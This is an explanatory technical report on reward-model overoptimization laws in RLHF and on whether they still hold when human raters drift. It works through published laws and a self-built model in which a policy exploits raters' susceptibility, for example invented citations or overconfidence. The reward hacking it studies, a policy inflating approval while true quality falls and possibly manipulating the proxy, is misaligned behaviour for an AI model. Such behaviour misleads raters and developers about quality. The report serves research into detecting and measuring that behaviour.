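# Do overoptimization laws hold when the human raters change?

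## What overoptimization laws say and what they hold fixed

Overoptimization happens when a developer trains a model too hard to score well on an imperfect measure of quality. At first the score and the quality rise together. Past some point the score keeps rising while quality stalls or drops, because further gains in score come from errors in the measure. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For language models, the measure usually comes from human judgments. Since 2022 researchers have had formulas, known as overoptimization laws, for how high quality rises and when it starts to fall. They fitted those formulas using a judge that never changed. Human raters tire, learn, leave and get used to what they see, so it matters what the formulas contain and what the experiments behind them held fixed.

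### From human choices to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call this distribution the policy. To train the policy on human judgment, a developer samples two responses to the same prompt and asks a rater which is better. The developer uses many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how much a rater would like the response.

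The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Under it every response has a hidden reward r, and a rater picks response A over response B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

When two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of one point gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary. It also uses a single r for the whole dataset, regardless of who did the rating or when.

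Once the reward model exists, the developer optimizes the policy against its score, which is called the proxy because it stands in for true quality. The simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses, scores them all, and keeps the top one, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning updates the weights in many small steps that make high-scoring responses more probable. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

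Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from the optimized policy π, where π₀ is the starting policy. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as π favours responses that π₀ rarely produced. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n, most papers skip the averaging and use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, not its exact value. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true KL divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.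 The formula is close to the true value when each response is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, a condition that long answers easily meet but one-word answers may not.

The laws measure optimization distance as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. The choice also had an empirical basis, since *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had reported that reward-model scores rise roughly linearly with √KL.

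### Two laws from a frozen judge

The standard laws come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The three OpenAI researchers wanted to measure how true quality changes with d, but doing this with human raters would have taken far more labels than they could pay for. They replaced the raters with an existing 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality.

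The policy, in most runs a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained on human-written demonstrations, produced pairs of responses. The gold model scored each pair, and the researchers always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the labels had no noise. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They held out a tenth for validation and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or PPO, and had the gold model score the results at each distance from the starting policy. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

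One of their sample prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy of 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it picked a sentence about a tornado: proxy 0.90, gold −0.34. At n = 30,000 the winner was a description of a pothole, at 0.95 and 0.55. On a single prompt the gold score jumps about like this. Averaged over many prompts it follows a smooth curve, and Gao and colleagues found that the shape depends on the method:

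| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward R | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Location of the peak, d* | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/4β | βd* |
| Back to the starting level at | 2d* | about 2.72d* |

In both formulas, α sets the rise and β sets the fall, but each method has its own values of α and β. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d* = α/2β, and substituting this into the law gives a height of α²/4β. (One caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that point the bracket in the law equals β, so the height is βd*.

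The coefficients in this example are invented. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n peak lies at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples. The average response there is one standard deviation better than at the start. The gain falls to 0.95 by n = 1,000 and to 0.66 by n = 60,000. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning peak lies at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a height of 1.36. This peak is more sensitive to errors in β because its location depends on α/β in an exponent. Raising β by a tenth makes the best-of-n peak come 9% earlier in d and the reinforcement-learning peak 17% earlier.

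The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n law than for the reinforcement-learning law. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. If their coefficients were similar to those in the example, most of the decline lay in the range they had not yet seen. They chose the form of the reinforcement-learning law after seeing all the data, and only then checked how well a fit to the low-KL part extended to the rest. They also concede that this law cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope but extrapolates much worse, while using a power of d adds a parameter and ends up close to the logarithm anyway.

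Later work has not established the logarithmic term either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) applied the law to methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They replaced the gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4 and found the same rise and fall. The reinforcement-learning law had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but the best-of-n law, a quadratic in d, fit about as well.

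### What α and β respond to

With policy size and data held constant, larger proxies have a smaller β, which makes the gold reward peak higher and after more optimization. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients change smoothly with the proxy's parameter count, roughly logarithmically. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit all proxy sizes, and only β had to fall as the proxy grew. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helps. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies barely beat chance. Above that, the gold reward improves with more data, but α and β don't follow smooth trends.

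Policy size had little effect on where gold reward peaked. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to the training objective did not change the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence; the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

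Gao and colleagues also offer an interpretation of the two coefficients, α and β, that is useful for thinking about raters. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the gold reward rises by only Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each point of proxy score. If the variances are equal, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy score. Noise of this kind can slow the rise in gold reward but never reverse it, so Gao and colleagues link it to α. They attribute β mostly to the proxy's errors on responses unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after length has stopped helping.

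Their reading is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The single hump is not mathematically guaranteed either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that under best-of-n, with a fixed proxy and any bounded true reward, the curve either runs in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. But boundedness alone does not seem to be enough. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 20th and 40th percentiles of proxy score, 1 again between the 98th and 99th, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward is then 0.21 at n = 1, 0.06 at n = 5, 0.25 at n = 70 and 0.05 at n = 300, so the curve turns twice. Real proxies are rarely this badly matched to the true reward. Still, a second bump in a measured curve would not by itself prove that the raters had changed.

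Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same progress, so the same distance d represents different amounts of progress under the two methods, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare them. Even a small d can be unsafe if the proxy's scores have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not rare enough. Some policies then lie arbitrarily close to the starting one yet have an arbitrarily high average proxy score. This is known as catastrophic Goodhart, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a different divergence to rule it out.

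### What stood still

Gao and colleagues could write the gold reward as a function of d alone because nothing else in the experiment changed during a run. The gold model had frozen weights and no memory, so it would return the same result for a given pair regardless of when it scored the pair or what it had scored before. Human raters may judge the same pair differently depending on when they see it and what they have already rated.

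The proxy was also trained only once, then kept fixed while the policy moved away from the responses the proxy had been trained on. This is close to practice, since developers commonly keep a reward model fixed during a run, although many retrain it between runs. Gao and colleagues extended the reinforcement-learning law in theory to repeated rounds of retraining, assuming that α and β stay constant throughout.

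Because both reward models were frozen, the proxy overrated any given response by the same amount from the first step to the last. Optimization could find these errors but could not add or remove any. α and β describe this fixed set of errors as the policy encounters them while moving away from its starting point. This would also explain why policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the same distance, since the errors depended only on the two reward models.

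The main limitation that Gao and colleagues name is that their set-up captures only the gap between the proxy and the labels. There is also a gap between the labels and what people actually want, which can cause overoptimization too. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The riddle shows the same gap, since the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which made the pothole the better answer by definition in the experiment. When people do the rating, their approval replaces the gold score, and true quality may differ from that approval too.

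Their other caveat is that the laws may break down if the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They doubted that their own models were capable enough to do this but expected that later systems might be, so they advised caution in extrapolating.

### The 2026 law in comparisons and distance

Recent work still uses the 2022 forms. *EPIG-Tree* (2026), a method for using computation efficiently in reinforcement learning, borrows both of their penalty terms, d² and d log d, and says they have yet to be stress-tested. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also plots gold scores against KL divergence, but states that the plot is not a fitted law.

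Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so the smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

They derive it from a stripped-down model in which every response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. The average gain then cannot exceed

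σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K half of the bound holds however much the policy has learned. If the starting policy carries no information about the rewards, moving K nats away from it can gain at most σ√(2K). The M half comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average no more than 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about almost all the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The gain is therefore limited to what the policy can get by choosing among the responses that were compared, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that reach the bound up to a constant factor. They advise letting K grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

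The new law agrees with the old ones while quality is rising. Since K = d², the bound σ√(2K) is a straight line in d, like the αd term for best-of-n, and in this idealized setting α could not exceed about 1.41σ. The reinforcement-learning law has an infinite slope at the start, so it exceeds the bound there, as its inventors' reservation would suggest. The new law differs from the old ones when quality falls, because the bound levels off into a ceiling. It has no counterpart to β, so it cannot be used to estimate how much quality a developer loses by optimizing too far.

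For the test, Aouad and colleagues used a frozen gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, ran best-of-n up to 8,192 samples on 128 fresh prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explains 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explains 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms are indistinguishable at that size, but √log M fits clearly better with the larger proxies and noiseless labels. Only this half of the law has been fitted to data, and only at the peaks. It implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 11%.

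They also tried noisy labels, the closest this line of work comes to an inconsistent rater. Instead of always marking the response with the higher gold reward, they drew each label at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The upper bound does not change. The guaranteed gain also keeps its form, with a constant that depends on how large the noise is relative to the spread of rewards. In experiments with the two smaller proxies, the √log M line still explained about 95 to 96% of the variation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had earlier added noise more crudely, by flipping a quarter of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time. They found that scoring responses cautiously with an ensemble of five proxies removed nearly all overoptimization under best-of-n,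 with or without the noise.

This kind of noise adds random variation to the labels but doesn't change the underlying judgment. The standard stayed the same from the first comparison to the last, both with the 70-billion-parameter gold model and with the 7-billion-parameter one that Coste and colleagues used. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

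## How a change in the rater changes the curve

A change in the raters can flatten an overoptimization curve, make it peak earlier, or have no effect on it. The effect depends on the raters' role in training and on which part of their judgment changed.

### Labelling, live scoring and evaluation

Human raters can do three jobs. As labellers, they compare responses, and a developer trains a reward model on those comparisons. As live scorers, they supply the score that the optimizer maximizes, without a reward model. As evaluators, they judge the training checkpoints, and the developer draws the curve from their judgments.

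Labelling is the usual arrangement, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the resulting preferences as noisy and possibly heterogeneous. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls training on these preferences offline when all the comparisons exist before optimization starts, and online when the developer collects more during optimization. A live scorer might be a person who picks the best of n responses by hand, or a user whose thumbs-up is used directly in the next day's update. Online training with very frequent retraining comes close to live scoring.

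Gao and colleagues used the same frozen gold model for labelling and evaluation, so the labels and the curve reflected the same standard. Human labellers and evaluators may work months apart, and they may not share a standard.

Once the developer freezes the reward model, changes in the raters can affect only the evaluation, because the checkpoints depend on the starting policy, the reward model and the optimizer. If the raters learn to spot a trick a week after handing in their comparisons, training still produces the same checkpoints, with the same true quality at every d. But the raters may approve of those checkpoints less, and a developer who treats human approval as the gold reward will then fit a different α and β even though the policy hasn't changed.

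### Unfamiliar responses and unchanged raters

A rater's judgments can get much worse during a run even if the rater hasn't changed. Suppose a rater never checks citations and trusts any response that includes them. Early on, the policy seldom invents a citation, so this habit does little harm. Later the policy invents them constantly, and the rater, who still doesn't check, approves most of those responses.

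The laws for frozen proxies already account for unfamiliar responses. Gao and colleagues' proxies scored responses unlike their training data while their weights stayed fixed, and β includes the resulting damage. A second term for unfamiliar responses would count that damage twice. A bend in the scores doesn't prove that the scorer has changed, because Gao and colleagues found that a frozen proxy's scores under best-of-n flatten slightly as d grows, enough for a straight line to fit poorly.

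In this section, a rater has changed if they would later judge the same pair of responses differently for reasons other than chance.

### Leniency, noise and susceptibility

The simplest change is a uniform shift in leniency. If a rater starts to like every response two points more, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same choices, because it depends only on the difference between two rewards. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) states more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the preferences unchanged. Raters can therefore grow more generous overall, or more generous on medical questions than on coding questions, without affecting a reward model trained on pairs.

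A rater's general leniency cancels out in pairwise comparisons but not in absolute scores. If raters score one checkpoint in March and another in June, and become half a point more generous in between, the later checkpoint scores half a point higher for the same quality. Leniency towards one kind of response, such as a long or confident one, doesn't cancel even in pairwise comparisons, because the two responses may differ in length or confidence.

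Pure noise makes a rater less consistent without changing what the rater prefers on average. In the Bradley–Terry model, tripling the noise has the same effect as dividing every reward gap by three, so the better of two responses one point apart wins 58% of the time instead of 73%. The ranking of the responses and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. With enough labels, a developer therefore recovers the same reward function on a smaller scale and gets the same optimized policy at any given d. But the developer needs about nine times as many comparisons to estimate a small gap with the same relative precision.

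With too few labels, noise leaves lasting errors in the reward model, which the optimizer can exploit like any other errors. Aouad and colleagues suspect this is why their law fitted slightly less well with noisy labels, which need larger datasets before the errors average out.

Averaging labels reduces error only if the errors don't all lean the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) models each judgment as depending on the rater's state, such as strain after hours of distressing material. States that vary independently around a stable preference behave like noise, but a common state can bias many judgments in the same direction, and collecting more labels doesn't remove that bias.

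In one example, raters make 20% of their judgments under strain, which raises their chance of choosing a comforting response by 15 percentage points. Across the whole dataset, this moves a 50% preference to 53%, and a reward model that fits the labels exactly raises the reward gap between the comforting response and its rival by 0.12. Optimization with a KL penalty then multiplies the odds of the comforting response over its rival by exp(0.12/penalty), or about 3.3 for a penalty of 0.1.

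Correlation between raters doesn't change the average push, but it makes the push harder to measure. In another of their calculations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups, and provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these values for illustration, and they present the effect as a hypothesis for audits to test.

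Pushing raters towards one kind of response changes their susceptibility, which is how much an exploit counts towards their approval. This changes which responses the optimizer searches for, so it can change the shape of the curve.

### A model with one exploit

The following model is this report's own illustration. Each response has a quality component X and an amount Z of some exploit. Under the starting policy, X and Z are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Z might measure how confident a response sounds, with zero as the level that the evidence warrants. The rater's approval is

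A = X + wZ,

where w is the susceptibility. True quality is

Q = X − cZ²,

so a response loses quality when it sounds either too confident or too timid, and the loss grows with the square of the error.

The optimizer multiplies the probability of each response by exp(λA) and rescales the results to add up to one. This is exponential tilting, which gives the highest average approval at a given KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues used it alongside best-of-n as an idealized form of reinforcement learning. Tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean without changing its variance. The mean of X becomes λ and the mean of Z becomes λw.

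The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared difference between their means. Here it is λ²(1 + w²)/2. Setting this equal to d² gives λ = d√(2/(1 + w²)). Average quality rises by λ through X, and it falls by cλ²w² because the average of Z² has grown by λ²w². The gain over the starting policy is therefore

R(d) = d√(2/(1 + w²)) − 2cw²d²/(1 + w²).

This has exactly the form of the best-of-n law, d(α − βd), with

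α = √(2/(1 + w²)) and β = 2cw²/(1 + w²).

Susceptibility lowers α because the optimizer uses part of its distance on the exploit instead of on quality. It raises β because it leads the optimizer to push the exploit to harmful levels. If the exploit were merely useless (c = 0), susceptibility would still lower α, but β would be zero.

With c = 0.25, the model gives the following curves for raters who never change:

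| Susceptibility w | α | β | Peak at d | Height of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 6.32 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 1.13 | 0.44 |

When the rater's susceptibility w is 0, the slope is √2, the most any policy can gain per unit of d under the bound of Aouad and colleagues. The peak height is 1/(4cw²), so halving w makes the best attainable gain four times as large.

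In the model, noise in live scoring also changes the curve, but only by stretching it along the horizontal axis. Suppose a fresh random error with variance 2 enters every score, and the developer still computes d from the number of samples. Part of that nominal distance then comes from selecting samples with lucky errors. With w = 1, the peak moves from d = 2 to d = 2.83, but its height stays at 1.00. A change in w, by contrast, alters the best quality that optimization can reach.

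### When susceptibility moves during a run

Now suppose w changes as optimization proceeds, and the optimizer always uses the current rater's approval, as it does with live scoring. At each d, the developer goes back to the starting policy and tilts it towards what the rater approves of at that point. In one case, w falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 as d goes from 0 to 4. In another, it rises from 1 to 1.5.

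Dividing the best-of-n law by d gives α − βd, a straight line with slope −β. The table gives this ratio for each case, along with the α and β of a line fitted to the four values.

| d | w stays at 1 | w falls to 0.5 | w rises to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.78 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.86 | −0.60 |
| Fitted α | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Fitted β | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.42 |

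When w falls, quality rises all the way to d = 4, where the gain is 3.46, and the fitted β is close to zero. Overoptimization appears to vanish because the peak moves as the rater changes, and it stays beyond the optimizer's current position. If the rater were frozen at any moment, the curve would have a peak. That peak is at d = 2 for the initial rater, 3.14 for the rater at d = 2, and 6.32 for the rater at d = 4. If the rater stopped changing at d = 4, quality would start to fall once optimization passed d = 6.32.

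When w rises, the gain peaks at 0.71, near d = 1.4, and falls back to zero by about d = 2.65. With a frozen rater at w = 1, the gain there would still be 0.89. The fitted β is 0.42, above the raters' own range of 0.25 to 0.35, because each point belongs to a different curve. As w rises, α falls and β grows, and both changes lower the later points. A straight-line fit assumes a constant α, so it overestimates β to account for the whole decline, and it overestimates α as well.

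A fall in the raters' susceptibility w lowers the fitted β for true quality when they supply the training signal, but raises the fitted β for approval when they only evaluate. If the reward model is frozen at w = 1, the mean of X and the mean of Z both equal d, and true quality follows d − 0.25d². Evaluators with susceptibility w give these checkpoints an average approval of d(1 + w). If w falls from 1 to 0.5 over the run as before, measured approval is 2d − 0.125d², and its β of 0.125 comes entirely from the evaluators. If w rises to 1.5 instead, the measured β is −0.125.

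### What approval can't show

A developer who has only the raters' approval will see steady progress in every case. Under live scoring, average approval is

d√(2(1 + w²)).

At d = 4, approval is 6.3 when w has fallen to 0.5, 8.0 when it has stayed at 1, and 10.2 when it has risen to 1.5. Approval is highest where true quality is lowest. The formula for approval doesn't include the harm c, so approval doesn't indicate how much damage the exploit does.

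The three numbers differ, so a developer who knew that only w had changed could infer w from approval. In practice, other things may change too. Suppose approval is uX + wZ, where u is the attention the rater pays to quality. Average approval is then d√(2(u² + w²)), which is the same for a rater who has become less susceptible (u = 1, w = 0.5) as for one who pays less attention to quality (u = 0.5, w = 1). At d = 4, both give an average approval of 6.3, but true quality has risen by 3.46 with the first rater and fallen by 3.87 with the second.

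Win rates are even less informative. If the rater always picks the response with more approval, the optimized policy beats the starting policy with probability Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 84% at d = 1 and 98% at d = 2, for any u and w. A larger w raises the optimized policy's average approval and the spread of approval in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Bradley–Terry noise would make the win rate depend slightly on w, but still not on c. To find out which case holds, a developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the raters.

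### Raters who adapt at their own speed

So far w has moved in step with d, by assumption. A rater's judgment more plausibly responds to exposure over time. A simple rule for this is

dw/dt = b(1 − w) ∓ azw,

where z is the average exploit level in the responses the rater sees. The term b(1 − w) pulls susceptibility back to its normal value of 1, as a rater forgets what exposure has taught, and a measures how strongly exposure acts. The minus sign gives recovery, in which seeing the exploit makes the rater warier. The plus sign gives entrenchment, in which the rater gets used to the exploit and comes to expect it.

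Under recovery with a constant z, susceptibility settles where the two terms cancel, at

w = 1/(1 + az/b).

This is above zero for any finite exposure, so the rater recovers only partially, and recovers even less if the policy keeps adapting. With a = 0.25b, optimizing a policy to d = 2 against a rater with w = 1 gives z = 2. If the developer then freezes the policy, w settles at 0.67. If the optimizer instead keeps adjusting to the rater at d = 2, w settles at 0.71, because the optimizer uses the exploit less as the rater grows warier, so the rater sees less of it.

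With entrenchment, the same feedback pushes w higher. If the policy is frozen at z = 2, w settles at 2. If the policy keeps adjusting, each rise in w increases the reward for the exploit, the optimizer uses more of it, and w climbs to 3.05. As w grows, z approaches d√2, and once ad√2 reaches b, the pull back to normal is too weak to stop w from growing. So w settles only if the distance d is below b/(a√2), or 2.83 with these numbers. Beyond that, w grows without limit in the model, though real raters would presumably hit some ceiling.

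The curve depends on how fast the policy is optimized relative to how fast the raters adapt. If optimization is much faster, the run ends before w changes, and the frozen law holds with the raters' initial susceptibility. If optimization is much slower, the raters finish adapting at each d before the policy moves further. The table shows the gain in true quality at both extremes, with a = 0.25b and c = 0.25.

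| d | Fast optimization | Slow, with recovery | Slow, with entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.89 (w = 0.82) | 0.49 (w = 1.40) |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.64 (w = 0.71) | −0.92 (w = 3.05) |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.28 (w = 0.64) | falls towards −4.5 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 2.85 (w = 0.58) | falls towards −8 |

With these values, slow optimization against recovering raters has no peak, but this depends on how well the raters learn. When a/b is smaller than c, the slow curve eventually turns down too, because the remaining susceptibility does more harm than the extra optimization does good. Entrenchment makes the slow curve peak earlier, at about d = 0.9, with a height of only 0.50.

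At intermediate speeds, w lags behind its resting value, and d no longer determines quality. Two runs can reach the same distance, one in a day and the other in three months, and end up with different quality against the same group of raters. The frozen laws cannot capture this difference because they are functions of d alone.

The raters keep changing after fast optimization ends. If the developer stops at d = 2 and keeps the policy fixed, the policy's true gain stays at 1.00. Average approval starts at 4.0, then drifts down to 3.3 under recovery or up to 6.0 under entrenchment. A developer who monitored approval after release would see the product appear to get worse under recovery and better under entrenchment, even though its responses stayed the same.

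### A second exploit

Raters usually have more than one weakness. With a second exploit in the model, approval is X + w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂. At d = 2, with both weights at 1, the policy uses each exploit at an average level of 1.63. If the raters learn about the first exploit and w₁ falls to 0.25, the policy's use of it drops to 0.49 at the same d. Its use of the second rises to 1.97, although w₂ hasn't changed, because moving less along the first exploit leaves more of the distance for whatever else raises approval.

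Whether quality improves depends on how harmful each exploit is. If the harm c is 0.25 for both, the gain rises from 0.30 to 0.94. If the second exploit is more than about three times as harmful as the first, the gain falls. With harms of 0.25 and 1, for example, it falls from −1.70 to −1.97. In that case, an experiment that tests raters only on the exploit they have learned to spot would look like a clear success, so recovery from one exploit doesn't show that β has fallen overall.

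### How far the model can be trusted

The model simplifies real training in ways that matter. It restarts from the original policy at each d, so anything learned from an earlier rater disappears at once. A trained policy would keep some of what it had learned, so both the benefits and the damage from a change in raters would probably appear later. The model also assumes that all raters share one w, that approval is linear and that harm is exactly quadratic. The values of a, b and c are invented. Tilting gives a curve of the best-of-n form, but Gao and colleagues fitted their reinforcement-learning runs with a logarithmic term, so the fitted values of β above don't carry over to PPO.

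The directions of the effects depend on fewer assumptions than their sizes do. An exploit that uses up optimization distance lowers α, and one that does more harm at higher levels produces a fall that grows with w. Researchers can therefore use the model to decide what to look for in data, such as a fitted β higher than that of any frozen rater. To predict the sizes of the effects, they would need to measure w and how fast it changes.

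### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of models that change the data they learn from. Its first example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper describes such cases with a map from each deployed model to the data that results. When human raters judge a policy's responses, the policy is the model and their judgments are the data.

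"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two kinds of good outcome. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it has brought about, so that retraining would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it would itself bring about. In the paper's example, a forecaster chooses θ and predicts that a coin will land heads with probability ½ + θX, where X is +1 or −1. The coin's bias depends partly on the forecast, and it lands heads with probability ½ + (μ + εθ)X. The stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

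With μ = ε = 0.2, these come to 0.25 and 0.33. The stable forecast matches the coin's probability exactly and has an average squared error of 0.188. The optimal forecast is slightly off but makes the coin more predictable, so its error is lower, at 0.183. The difference is small here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under suitable conditions. Without such conditions the gap can be large, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where stable points are arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

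A policy and its raters can likewise settle into a stable but bad state. In the model above, entrenched raters at d = 2 settle at a susceptibility of w = 3.05. The policy gets the highest ratings possible at that distance from raters with this susceptibility, and it keeps their susceptibility where it is. Both then stay the same, but true quality is 0.92 below where it started, so steady approval over many rounds is not evidence of good quality.

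Perdomo and colleagues also show that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and the data respond only weakly to the model. If the response is too strong, retraining can fail to converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least a half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The limit on d under entrenchment is a similar condition, since raters settle only if the effect of exposure is weak compared with the pull back to normal. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes adding a penalty as a remedy, to slow retraining and prevent large jumps between rounds.

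The original theory, by Perdomo and colleagues, assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. This fits raters poorly, because a rater with a memory violates the assumption. For the same policy at d = 2, w is 1 on the first day and, under recovery, about 0.67 some months later. The theory applies directly only when updates are so slow that raters always settle before the next one, since the settled w then depends only on the policy.

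*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) studies what happens when a decision-maker, such as the operator of a spam filter, and the people who adapt to its decisions change at different speeds. When the decision-maker updates much more slowly, people have adjusted to each filter before the next one arrives, and the operator can plan for that adjustment. When the decision-maker updates much faster, people can plan for its response instead. Ride-sharing drivers have done this by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logging back on.

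A developer who optimizes slowly is like the slow operator and can choose d with the raters' eventual state in mind, while one who optimizes fast only reacts to the raters as they are. Zrnic and colleagues find that in a standard classification problem both sides do better when the people lead, but there is no reason to expect this of raters. Their result concerns people who adapt to get a better decision for themselves, whereas a rater who gets used to an exploit isn't trying to gain anything.

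### The Lucas critique

Economists had the same problem with curve-fitting in the 1970s. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected to using relationships estimated from past data to predict the effects of a new government policy. Those relationships depend on people's behaviour, which depends on the policy in force, so a change in policy also changes the coefficients.

His best-known example concerns inflation and output. Producers see the price of their own goods, but they can't immediately tell whether a rise reflects demand for those goods or a general rise in prices. They produce more when prices are higher than they expected. While average inflation stays steady, there is a stable relationship in the data between higher inflation and higher output. If a government permanently raised inflation to get more output, producers would come to expect the higher inflation and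 output would return to its trend.

For overoptimization, α and β correspond to the estimated coefficients, and the training schedule corresponds to government policy. A developer might estimate β = 0.25 from a fast run in the model above. The fit would be perfect, and the fitted curve would peak at d = 2 with a gain of 1.00. If the developer then spread the same optimization over months, with raters who become entrenched, stopping at d = 2 would leave quality 0.92 below the starting level. With raters who recover, stopping there would be too early and would give up most of the available gain. The fast run contains no information about either outcome because w stayed constant during it.

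Lucas stressed that accurate short-term forecasts don't answer this objection. Forecasters in his day regularly adjusted their equations to correct for recent errors, which kept their next few predictions accurate. He argued that this accuracy was no evidence that the equations could predict the effects of a different policy. Similarly, if a developer refits β every few checkpoints, the updated curve may predict the next checkpoint well and still be useless for choosing between a fast schedule and a slow one.

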